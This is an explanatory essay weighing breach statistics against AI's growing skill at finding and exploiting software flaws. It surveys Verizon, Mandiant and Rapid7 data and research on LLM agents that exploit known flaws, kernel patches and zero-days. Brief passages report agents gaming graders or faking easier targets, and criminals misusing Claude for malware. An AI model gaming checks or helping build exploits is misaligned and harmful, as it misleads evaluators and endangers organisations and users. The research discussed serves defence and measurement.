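# Does AI vulnerability discovery matter much when most breaches exploit known weaknesses?

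## The argument from breach data, and the figures behind it up to 2025

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to make the software do what it should not. An exploit is the working code or procedure that takes advantage of it. Finding vulnerabilities used to require scarce specialists and a lot of patience. AI systems now do much of this work quickly, and security people disagree about how much more dangerous this makes the world. Sceptics point to past break-ins, where most intruders got in with a stolen password, by deceiving an employee, or through a flaw that already had a patch.

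*Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (Elze, 2026), written for the security consultancy TrustedSec, made this argument ten days after the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. Elze accepts that the model has this ability but argues that it distracts people from what actually hurts most organisations: ransomware crews (criminals who lock up or steal data and demand payment), stolen credentials, phishing, neglected equipment exposed to the internet, known vulnerabilities, and internal networks that let an intruder move around freely. A crew that can buy a working password has little use for a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone attacks, or could attack, before the vendor has a patch. A 2026 post on the blog of ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors and managers, sponsored by the training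 company QA, also accepts that most breaches need nothing so advanced, although the rest of the post emphasises how much AI changes.

Elze also describes how criminals in the early 2010s could cheaply rent an exploit kit called Blackhole, and how a later kit, Angler, industrialized the method. An exploit kit sits on a web server, checks which browser and plug-ins each visitor has, and sends an exploit that fits. Most of those exploits were for flaws that already had patches, so the kits mainly worked against people who had not updated. The renter needed web traffic and a way to make money, but no skill at writing exploits. Automated attacks on known flaws are therefore older than the AI systems that now worry people. By Elze's account, the kits eventually declined because Java and Flash plug-ins disappeared from browsers and new protections in Windows made exploits less reliable. Attackers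 then moved on to abusing ordinary office features, such as macros.

### From discovery to remediation

Researchers, makers' own engineers, criminals and spy agencies all find vulnerabilities. A finder who wants a flaw fixed reports it privately to the maker, and the maker writes a patch. The flaw also gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability a number. According to Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*, an authorised numbering body reserves the number, issues it, and then publishes the entry, and the US National Vulnerability Database typically comes last.

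From then on the flaw is a known vulnerability, which researchers also call a one-day or n-day. Disclosure helps attackers as well as defenders, because an attacker can compare the software before and after the patch, work out where the mistake was, and write an exploit for machines that still run the old version. An organisation closes the hole through remediation, which means installing the patch or otherwise removing the flaw on every affected machine it has.

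Attackers often exploit a flaw before it is disclosed or patched. Time to exploit is the interval from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative when the attack came first. Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used before a public patch existed. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, used the CVE publication date as the point when defenders usually learn of a flaw. Of the 884 flaws first seen in attacks during 2025, about 29% were attacked on or before that date.

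Defenders are slow by comparison. The *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), from the telecoms company Verizon, examined 10,000 companies that had to fix flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities confirmed as exploited in real attacks. The companies fully fixed 38% of these flaws, in a median of 38 days. The median gap between a flaw's CVE entry and its arrival in the catalogue was five days, which Verizon uses as a generous estimate of the time to mass exploitation. Companies did better on a sample of 17 flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access gateways that face the internet, fully fixing 54% in a median of 32 days. But nine of those 17 flaws were in the catalogue by the day their CVE entry appeared. So even fairly diligent organisations spend weeks exposed to flaws that attackers are already using.

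### The other ways in

Many intruders exploit no software flaw. Some log in with stolen credentials, which are usernames, passwords and access keys that criminals collect with infostealers (malware that copies saved logins from an infected computer), find in public code repositories, or buy from other criminals. In 2024 one attacker used stolen credentials to reach about 165 customers of the data platform Snowflake. According to Verizon, credentials for roughly 80% of the accounts involved had leaked before, Snowflake did not require a second proof of identity at login, and the attacker built tools to go through the accounts in bulk. Intruders can also get in through a misconfiguration, such as a database left open to the internet.

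Attackers also get in by deceiving people. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) distinguishes phishing, where the attacker sends a message and waits for the victim to click or type in a password, from pretexting, where the attacker persuades the victim in a live exchange, often by phone. Phishing overlaps with the use of stolen credentials, because a password obtained by phishing may be used a month later. Investigators often cannot tell where a password came from, so some of the breaches Verizon attributes to stolen credentials probably began with phishing that nobody noticed.

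### How Verizon counts

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) is the usual source for figures on how intruders get in. Almost a hundred organisations contribute data, including large incident response firms, small forensic practices, law enforcement agencies and cyber insurers. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases, and codes everything in a common vocabulary called VERIS. In VERIS, an incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data, so an attack that only knocks a service offline is not a breach. The 2025 edition covers 22,052 incidents from November 2023 to October 2024, including 12,195 breaches.

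The chart that people quote shows initial access vectors, the ways intruders first got in, for 9,891 breaches. Verizon leaves out breaches that it classes as Error or Misuse. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology* defines Error as unintentional actions; a typical case is an employee sending a file to the wrong address. Open Risk Manual's *Misuse* defines misuse as something only trusted parties, such as insiders and partners, can commit. Verizon presumably excludes both because no outsider had to break in, so there is no way in to chart.

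In the 2025 edition, stolen credentials came first with 22%, exploitation of vulnerabilities second with 20%, and phishing third with about 15%. The 2026 edition put exploitation first. The shares had already been changing quickly before 2025. Verizon's *VISN Forum 2024 April Incident Insights* (2024), a set of slides with older data, put credentials at 49% and exploitation at 5%. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) then reported a 180% increase in exploitation, driven largely by extortion groups using zero-days in MOVEit, a file transfer program, and in similar products.

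Part of the fall in the credentials figure comes from a change in how Verizon counts breaches. For the 2025 edition, Verizon made the categories exclusive, so a breach involving both a password and an exploit no longer counted under both. This change cut the previous year's credentials figure from 38% to 31%. It left the earlier exploitation figures unchanged, so the new method does not explain the rise in exploitation.

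Verizon acknowledges the limits of its sample and does not claim that its findings represent all breaches. The margin of error for breaches is at most 0.9 percentage points, but that covers only random error. The dataset's contributors change over time, classified breaches are less likely to reach it, and Verizon included only a sample of ransomware cases, which are plentiful because the criminals post their victims' names. Credentials' two-point lead over exploitation is therefore too small to support a strong conclusion, but the finding that most of these breaches began without a software exploit is more reliable.

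### What the argument needs

Laid out in full, the practitioners' argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most breaches begin with stolen credentials, deception, misconfiguration or a known flaw.
2. Attackers already get all the access they can use by these means, so a larger supply of new flaws would gain them little.
3. AI's skill at discovery mainly enlarges the supply of new flaws.
4. Therefore that skill will do little to the number of breaches, or to the harm they cause.

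Breach data support the claim that most breaches begin with known weaknesses. They cannot establish that attackers already have all the access they can use, because that depends on attackers' costs and limits. The data record what attackers chose when a new flaw took an expert weeks or months to find, or a lot of money to buy. If new flaws become quick enough to find or cheap enough to buy, some attackers will choose differently.

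Elze's history of card theft is good evidence that attackers respond to changes in profitability. Thieves used to steal card numbers from shop tills on a huge scale, and Elze says they stopped when chip cards and better encryption made the data less useful. Attackers could presumably return to an abandoned method if it became more profitable. The MOVEit attacks also fit this pattern, since one group willing to use a zero-day against one widely installed product was enough to shift the yearly figures.

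A reasonable reply is that discovery may not be what holds attackers back. In the 2024 edition of its report, Verizon doubted that AI would make much difference to attackers, partly because they already seemed to have a healthy supply of zero-days. Charrier and colleagues linked only nine of the zero-days of 2025 to financially motivated groups, which fits equally well with criminals rarely wanting zero-days or rarely being able to get them. Even if zero-days became easy to get, criminals might use them in place of passwords without attacking more victims. A gang that can only negotiate with a limited number of companies a month would have the same number of victims however it got in. Breach shares can't show whether discovery limits attackers or whether easier discovery would add victims.

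A second difficulty is that the 20% for exploitation mixes zero-days with known flaws. Counting all of it as failure to patch overstates the practitioners' case, and counting all of it as zero-days understates it. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks first came to light through zero-day exploitation, but this is of limited help in separating the two because it counts flaws rather than victims. The percentage would be the same whether a flaw hit three victims as a zero-day and three thousand after the patch came out, or the reverse.

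Counting breaches also gives every breach the same weight. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, broke into US telecommunications companies, including Verizon, and recorded phone calls of senior political figures. Verizon included the known cases in its 2025 dataset but said they were too few to noticeably affect the statistics. Each of those intrusions counts as much as the theft of a small shop's customer list. Spies got in through an exploit in 70% of espionage breaches, compared with 20% of breaches overall, so a method with a modest share of all breaches can have a much larger share of the serious ones. The 70% includes exploits of known flaws as well as zero-days, so it does not measure how much newly discovered flaws help spies.

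An invented example shows how far the practitioners' point holds. Of 100 breaches, 20 begin with an exploited flaw, as in the 2025 edition. Of those 20, 5 involve zero-days and 15 involve known flaws. The 5 is a guess, roughly in line with VulnCheck's 29%, which is a share of flaws, not breaches. The example also assumes that extra attacks succeed as often as the old ones and that no attackers switch methods. If AI doubles the number of zero-day attacks, total breaches rise from 100 to 105. If it doubles the number of attacks on known flaws, they rise to 115, an increase that zero-day attacks would have to quadruple to match.

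On these numbers, the practitioners are right that even a large jump in zero-day attacks barely changes the number of breaches. But by the same numbers, attacks on known flaws are the larger worry, and AI can speed those up too. Elze himself says that if AI makes it easier to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, every delay in installing the patch becomes riskier. Severity also matters, because if the average zero-day breach did more than three times the damage of the average known-flaw breach, doubling the 5 zero-day breaches would do more harm than doubling the 15 known-flaw breaches.

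A flaw can also move from one group to the other. When an honest researcher uses AI to find a flaw and the maker patches it before anyone attacks, the flaw never adds to the 5. It becomes a known flaw on the day it is disclosed, and any organisation that has not yet installed the patch is exposed to it.

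## 2024 to early 2026: the first tests of AI on known and unknown flaws

Once a flaw is public, an attacker still has to turn its description or its patch into a working exploit. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI model could do this alone. The researchers used 91 lines of code to turn OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent, a language model that uses tools, looks at the results and chooses its next step. The agent could browse and search the web, type commands, edit files and run code. They tested it on 15 real vulnerabilities in open-source software, which they had set up on isolated machines.

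Given the CVE descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries. Individual tries succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5, eight openly available models and two common security scanners exploited none of the flaws. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited one flaw (7%).

Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. That was a fair summary of GPT-4, so in 2024 AI looked more like a danger to organisations that patch slowly than a useful source of zero-days. However, without descriptions of the flaws, the agent still correctly identified a third of them but could exploit only one of those. The descriptions therefore probably helped it exploit flaws as well as find them.

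The researchers estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, against $25 for a human expert working half an hour. The half hour was a rough estimate and looks low, because when the same University of Illinois group later reproduced 40 flaws by hand, each took 5 to 24 hours, including setting up the software.

These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 is several generations old. The argument about what they meant is still useful because it showed what a better test would need.

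### What the critics disputed

The security researcher Chris Rohlf replied within the month in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and linked from the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database. The agent could search the web, so it may have found and adapted them. GPT-4 failed when Rohlf gave it just the description of one flaw, because a necessary detail appeared only in the public exploits. He also thought 15 flaws was a very small sample, and he could not check the results because the researchers had released neither their prompts nor their code. Shanchieh Yang, a cybersecurity researcher whom Gregory (2024) interviewed for IBM, regarded language models as co-pilots that still needed human instruction, and wondered how much the agent had done without human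 help.

Fang and colleagues wrote in the paper that they withheld the prompts at OpenAI's request but would share them if asked. Rohlf was unpersuaded. He argued that secrecy hurts defenders most, because defenders should assume attackers already have similar tools. The paper has no real answer on the public exploits. It notes that many disclosures lack step-by-step instructions, but doesn't report how often the agent found such instructions anyway.

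Rohlf's objection is a good argument against the claim that GPT-4 could work out exploits for itself. It is less reassuring about the threat, because criminals can search the web too. An agent that fetches a public exploit and gets it running for a few dollars resembles the exploit kits of the 2010s, with less upkeep. The objection leaves open whether AI can exploit the many known flaws that have no published exploit.

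### Larger tests of known flaws

The Illinois group's next benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) was larger, and this time the researchers published the data and code. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 critical flaws in web applications. An automatic grader checked whether the agent had caused one of eight kinds of damage, such as reading private files or logging in as the administrator. One of the three agents was a team of specialists directed by a supervisor. This design came from the group's earlier *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), where it did up to 4.3 times better than previous agents on 14 flaws that were not described to the agents.

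The results were far below 87%, so the critics had been right to distrust a percentage based on 15 flaws. The paper's summary gives the best score as 13%, but its results section gives 13% without descriptions of the flaws and 25% with them. A team that included several of the benchmark's authors later audited it and found two faults in the grading. One let an agent pass by contacting a server itself instead of making the web application do so. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving hacking agents, collects the corrected figures, in which the best agent exploited about 12.5% of the flaws, or five of the 40, even with descriptions and five tries.

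One agent did better without descriptions of the flaws than with them. In the case that Zhu and colleagues examined, it had broken in through a flaw in the login form instead of the intended one. The login flaw was easier to exploit and would serve a real attacker equally well.

Scores rose sharply in early 2026. *CyberEvolver* lists two specialised systems that reached 30%, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 90% in February with neither descriptions nor source code. OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and the older version of the benchmark, so the 90% is not directly comparable with the corrected scores. Still, the best agents of 2025 had managed only about 29% on a single try under the faulty grading, even with descriptions. The gap that Fang and colleagues measured had mostly closed for this kind of web flaw in under two years.

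Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, came closer to answering Rohlf's question. In their system, CVE-GENIE, one group of agents gathers the public information about a flaw, the next installs the vulnerable version of the software, and others write an exploit and a program that checks whether it works. Further agents look for mistakes and for cheating, such as building a fake version of the software that is easier to attack. The researchers ran the system on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the models' training data ended.

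CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of the flaws it was tested on (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. No public exploit was available for 231 of the 428, which is strong evidence that these systems can do more than copy existing exploits, although in many cases they still had patches and security advisories to work from. On 15 easier flaws that the system could reliably reproduce with full information, it reproduced 9 when given only the CVE description.

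Shaikh (2026), in *FORGE*, reports that 198 of the failed attempts ran out of time or money, 110 failed to set up the software, and 52 hit other technical errors. Ullah and colleagues had capped each attempt at $5 and 45 minutes, and an attacker could spend more. An attacker also has less need to install the software, because the victim is already running it, though a private copy is useful for practice.

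In other ways the 51% overstates what an attacker could do. Some of the successes only crash a program, and no defender was watching. Every target was open-source, whereas many of the firewalls and remote-access gateways that intruders favour run closed software. The success rate was also much lower for desktop applications (18%) than for code libraries (73%).

Shaikh's system, FORGE, triggered 67.8% of 603 flaws from the same collection for $1.50 each, but in small applications that it had built to be easy to attack. Its success rate stayed near 68% regardless of a flaw's severity rating or its score on EPSS, a widely used forecast of whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Many organisations patch the high-scoring flaws first and leave the rest. If writing an exploit becomes about equally cheap for all of them, attackers may start using the low-scoring flaws too, though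 this is tentative because FORGE's targets were artificial.

### From a patch to a crash in the Linux kernel

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and on Android phones. The study used 100 kernel flaws that researchers had already proved exploitable in a Google reward programme. The agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, had no internet access and was given only the patch for each flaw, including the programmer's note on the change. It read the code, wrote test programs and ran them on a virtual machine with the unpatched kernel.

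The agent reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws in one run and 64 over repeated runs. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. Memorised exploits do not seem to explain much of this success. The agent reproduced 52% of the flaws patched after its training data ended and 59% of the earlier ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers removed the programmers' notes, its success rate fell to 39%. It reproduced only 29% of the flaws that depend on precise timing.

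The result matters because a kernel fix appears in the public source code before it reaches the versions people run, so attackers can read the patch before most users can install it. Pu and colleagues cite studies in which this delay often lasted dozens of days.

Success here meant crashing the kernel at the right spot. Turning a crash into control of the machine takes more work, but models have since improved at that too. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches.

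### Finding flaws that nobody has described

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, introduced a system called Naptime in June 2024. Naptime gives a language model the tools a human researcher uses: a browser for following code through a large program, a place to run scripts, and a debugger that shows what the program does with a given input. The model guesses where a mistake might be, tries an input, and revises the guess based on the result. An automatic check accepts a finding only if the program misbehaves, which removes most invented flaws. On a set of small test programs from Meta, Google reported scores up to twenty times as high as those first published for the test.

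Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, which Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind, moved on to real software. The team gave the agent a recent code change and asked it to look for similar mistakes that remained, rather than for any flaw it could find. In autumn 2024 it found a memory flaw in SQLite, a small database built into most phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the SQLite discovery among the field's early milestones, along with a zero-day that the researcher Sean Heelan found using OpenAI's o3 and reported in 2025.

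In July 2025 Google announced that its threat intelligence staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell which flaw it was. Colleagues used Big Sleep to find it, again in SQLite, and the developers patched it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild. Outsiders cannot check how close the attack was, because Google published little about the attackers. The agent also started from a lead supplied by humans, so the case is not evidence of unaided discovery. It does show that discovery can deprive attackers of a flaw they already know about. Breach statistics would not record this benefit, because they count only the breaches that happened.

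The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, produced better data. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch them without human help. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

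That is about fifty times CVE-GENIE's cost per known flaw, although a competition task could involve several flaws and also required patches. According to Pu and colleagues, the organisers left kernel tasks out of the final after only one team solved the kernel challenge in the semi-final.

By early 2026 the 2024 pattern was sometimes reversed, with AI finding flaws more easily than it exploited them. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, identified 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, while hundreds of attempts to exploit such flaws, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. A modern browser has layers of protection that the simple web applications in the 2024 test lacked, so whether finding or exploiting flaws is harder depends heavily on the target. In April 2026 the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*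 (2026), predicted that within months people would do much of the important work in the field simply by pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days.

### The maintainers' complaint

For much of this period, the people who received AI-written reports saw little sign of such ability. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. The project had paid rewards for valid security reports since 2019, and a team of seven handled the reports it received. In May 2025 Stenberg complained that the project had yet to see a single valid report made with AI's help. Many of the AI-written reports fluently and confidently described functions that did not exist or attacks that could not work, and several volunteers might spend hours establishing that a report described no real flaw.

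In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. This suggests that most of the bad reports were not obviously written by AI. The figures also reflect the people sending reports more than the best available tools, since anyone hoping for a reward could paste curl's code into a chatbot and forward the answer. Still, the share of valid reports had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years. Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of January 2026, after the programme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

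Stenberg's opinion of AI had already begun to change. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl project a long list of suspected mistakes that he had found with AI-based code analysers. The developers made about 50 fixes from his list, mostly for ordinary bugs with no security impact, and Stenberg praised the tools publicly. Most of the people sending slop evidently lacked Rogers's skill at choosing good tools and sifting their output.

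In early April 2026 Stenberg wrote that the flood of slop had become a flood of ordinary security reports, many of them good. Ending the rewards may have driven off some of the worst reporters, but it can't explain the good reports, and Rogers had sent his list before the rewards ended. The work had not become lighter, because a real report needs a patch, whereas a false one can be closed once someone recognizes it as false. Stenberg was now spending hours a day on the reports.

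## Breach data published in 2026, and what part AI played

In May 2026, Verizon published its annual breach report. For the first time in 19 editions, exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way attackers got in. It accounted for 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before, while credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%. The rise came too early to be explained by AI's new skill at finding flaws. The incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

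The fall in credential abuse is also partly due to a change in categories. Verizon began to chart pretexting separately, at 6%, and without that change credential abuse would have been 16%. Phishing stayed at 16%, so stolen logins, phishing and pretexting together still began more breaches (35%) than exploits did. Intruders also abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, often after getting in some other way. Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, adds that the four charted methods cover only 66% of breaches. Orlando works for a company that sells protection against stolen logins, but the arithmetic is right.

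Verizon's sample also changed, growing from 12,195 breaches to more than 22,000, partly because Verizon gained contributors and collected more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. One such campaign can shift the yearly figures, as MOVEit did, so some of the rise in exploitation may come from the new sources.

### More flaws to fix, and fewer fixed

Verizon's patching data offer a more ordinary explanation than AI. More than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they had from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, down from 38%, and left 16% entirely unfixed, up from 12%. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, which Verizon compares with 32 days the year before. However, Verizon's 2025 report gave 38 days for KEV flaws in general and 32 only for its sample of edge devices, so the true slowdown may be closer to five days than eleven.

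Organisations had more to fix in 2025. The median organisation faced 16 KEV flaws, up from 11 in 2024. Verizon also counted 527 million instances in scanning records, where each instance is one flaw on one machine. That was almost eight times as many as in 2022. After 28 days, 35% were still open, up from 27% in 2024. Defenders fixed 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaw, which was 30% more than in 2024 but a smaller share of a much larger total.

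In every year Verizon examined, 60% to 70% of instances were still open a week after detection, however well organised the defenders were. That would be a serious problem if AI let attackers exploit most new flaws within a day or two of disclosure, but attackers hardly needed such speed in 2025. Of the 991 KEV flaws with recent attack activity, nearly half were attacked almost every day that year, and four-fifths of that group had CVE numbers from before 2024.

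Slow patching therefore explains the rise in exploitation better than AI does, but it does not explain all of it, because some of the largest campaigns of 2025 began with zero-days.

Verizon gave AI a much larger part in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), writing that attackers were using AI to cut the time to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours". It gave no measurement for this and acknowledged there that the data predate the latest models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, Verizon also suggested that the rise could indicate attackers were already using AI to find and exploit more flaws.

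Others went further and presented the finding as one about AI. A wire story on Devdiscourse did so in its headline, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, attributed 31% of breaches to AI-assisted attacks in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Both are wrong, because the 31% includes every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI.

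### Why the datasets disagree

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, ranked exploits as the most common starting point for intrusions long before Verizon did. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits began 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 and ranked first for the sixth year running. That run started two years before ChatGPT came out, so recent AI cannot be what first made exploits the most common starting point. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

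The security company Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) gives the opposite ranking. In it, 43.9% of incidents began with a valid account that had no multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and exploitation came second at 24.6%.

One reason is that the companies see different victims. Ransomware featured in 42% of Rapid7's investigations but only 13% of Mandiant's, and ransomware crews can buy working logins instead of using exploits. Location also matters. In Verizon's data, exploits began 30% of breaches in North America and more than 40% in every other region. North America accounted for 82% of Rapid7's incidents.

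The categories don't match either. Rapid7's largest category is a missing defence, whereas Verizon and Mandiant mostly classify breaches by what the attacker did. Suppose a caller talks a help desk into resetting a password and then logs in to a system that requires only a password. Mandiant could file this under voice phishing, Verizon under pretexting, and Rapid7 under missing multifactor authentication. Mandiant also has a "prior compromise" category for cases where one group got in and handed the access to another. This category accounts for 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases and doesn't show how the first group got in.

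So which method ranks first depends on the dataset. Exploitation's share varies less, staying between a quarter and a third in all three, but it includes both zero-days and known flaws.

### Time to exploit

If AI were speeding up attackers, the effect might appear in the time to exploit. Google's analysts put the average at 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks in 2025 began on average a week before the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These figures seem to support the UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2025 forecast that AI would shrink the window for patching.

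These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before its patch, the average is minus 7 days.

The average also combines zero-day attacks with attacks that use exploits built by studying a patch. Attackers can't start building the second kind of exploit until the patch is released, so AI that speeds up this work can push the average towards zero, but only zero-days can make it negative. A fair test of the forecast would time only the attacks that followed a patch.

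The three flaws Mandiant reported as most exploited in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Attacks continued after the patches were released. At least two groups exploited the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more did so afterwards. Organisations that were slow to patch SharePoint were therefore exposed to at least five groups.

A website called the Zero Day Clock, which many well-known security people have endorsed, shows an even steeper fall. It claimed that time to exploit had dropped from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. Brian Martin, writing as Jericho, in *Zero Day Clock*, liked the idea but not the data. Martin works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database, so he has an interest in the matter, but his objections are specific:

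- The site defined time to exploit in two ways. In one place the count ended with confirmed exploitation, and in another with the availability of an exploit. Working code may exist for months before anyone attacks with it, or nobody may ever use it.
- Hardly anyone kept systematic lists of exploited flaws in 2018, where the chart begins. Many early attacks therefore have late dates or none.
- The site started counting from the CVE entry, which can appear well after a flaw becomes public. If a developer announces a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the CVE entry appears on Friday, the flaw looks like a zero-day even though defenders had two days' warning.

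The Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, compared with 89 in VulnDB. Martin thought the chart mostly reflected skewed data, but admitted he could hardly prove it without the raw data. He also thought language models could shorten exploit development considerably.

ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* supports the point about early records. It allows the date on which CISA listed a flaw to serve as the date of exploitation, but CISA's catalogue opened only in November 2021. A flaw that attackers used in the summer of 2018 could therefore be dated more than three years too late. The site fills some of these gaps with the dates when exploits were published, which again treats a published exploit as if it were an attack.

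Its yearly table groups flaws by the year in their CVE number, so the figures for recent years leave out flaws that attackers will take longer to exploit. The median time to exploitation is 771 days for 2018, 68 for 2022 and zero for 2025, but attackers have had years to start using a flaw from 2018 and little more than one year for most flaws from 2025.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. According to VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026), of the flaws first seen in attacks during 2025, attackers had used 29% by the day the CVE entry was published, another 9% within 31 days, another 26% within a year, and 36% only after more than a year. If every year's flaws followed this pattern, an analyst looking one year after publication would see only 64 of every 100 flaws that attackers would eventually use, and the median time from publication to first attack would be under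 a month. Once all 100 were visible, the median would be between one month and one year. The most recent years would therefore always look much faster, even if attackers had not sped up.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, partly avoids this by grouping flaws by when evidence of attacks first appeared, regardless of the flaws' age. For the 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's KEV catalogue in the first half of 2026, the median time from CVE publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. This figure differs from minus 7 days largely because the two measure different things.

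| Figure | Counts from | Counts to | Flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher: average of −7 days, 2025 | Release of the patch | First known exploitation | Exploited flaws that Google tracked |
| Rapid7: median of 5 days, 2025 | Publication of the flaw | CISA's listing | Severe flaws from that year that CISA listed |
| ZeroDayClock: median of 0 days, 2025 | Publication of the CVE entry | Earliest date in its sources | Exploited flaws with a 2025 CVE number |
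| Garrity: median of 80 days, early 2026 | Publication of the CVE entry | First evidence of exploitation | Flaws of any age, newly seen in attacks |

Even the fall from 120 to 80 days could reflect a larger supply of new flaws rather than faster attackers, because the number of published CVEs rose 45% over the previous six months. The share of flaws attacked on or before publication fell from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. That number should have grown if AI had greatly sped up attacks on new flaws by mid-2026, although evidence of attacks often surfaces late.

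### What attackers used AI for

For the 2026 edition of its breach report, Verizon worked with Anthropic to obtain more direct evidence. The data covered 793 malicious users of Anthropic's model Claude, all of whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Their activity was sorted using ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median user sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

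Most of the malware observations involved known techniques. In the median case, 55 known malicious programs already did what the user wanted, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling methods that defenders already knew how to detect. According to Devdiscourse, Verizon also warned that this conclusion might soon be obsolete.

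The rarity figure is less informative about zero-days because ATT&CK has a single entry for exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing server, whether the flaw is ten years old or known only to the attacker. A user could get a zero-day exploit from Claude and still appear to be using a common technique.

Orlando reports that 44% of the AI-assisted work on getting into a network concerned phishing and 32% concerned exploiting vulnerabilities. Yet phishing's share of breaches barely changed. Orlando suggests that AI may be improving the work of weak attackers without getting them past organisations that can already detect phishing. The number of phishing breaches could also have grown while their share stayed flat, because other kinds of breach grew too.

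*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) extends Anthropic's study by a month, to 832 banned accounts. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how far the model could help, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

*Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that less than 1% of users in the data Anthropic gave Verizon were at high or critical risk, so nearly all the growth must have been from low to medium, which makes the increase less alarming than it sounds. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it, but they also saw more users asking for help inside networks those users had already entered. Such requests were uncommon overall: 69% of the accounts used Claude to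 develop tools, mostly malware, while 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

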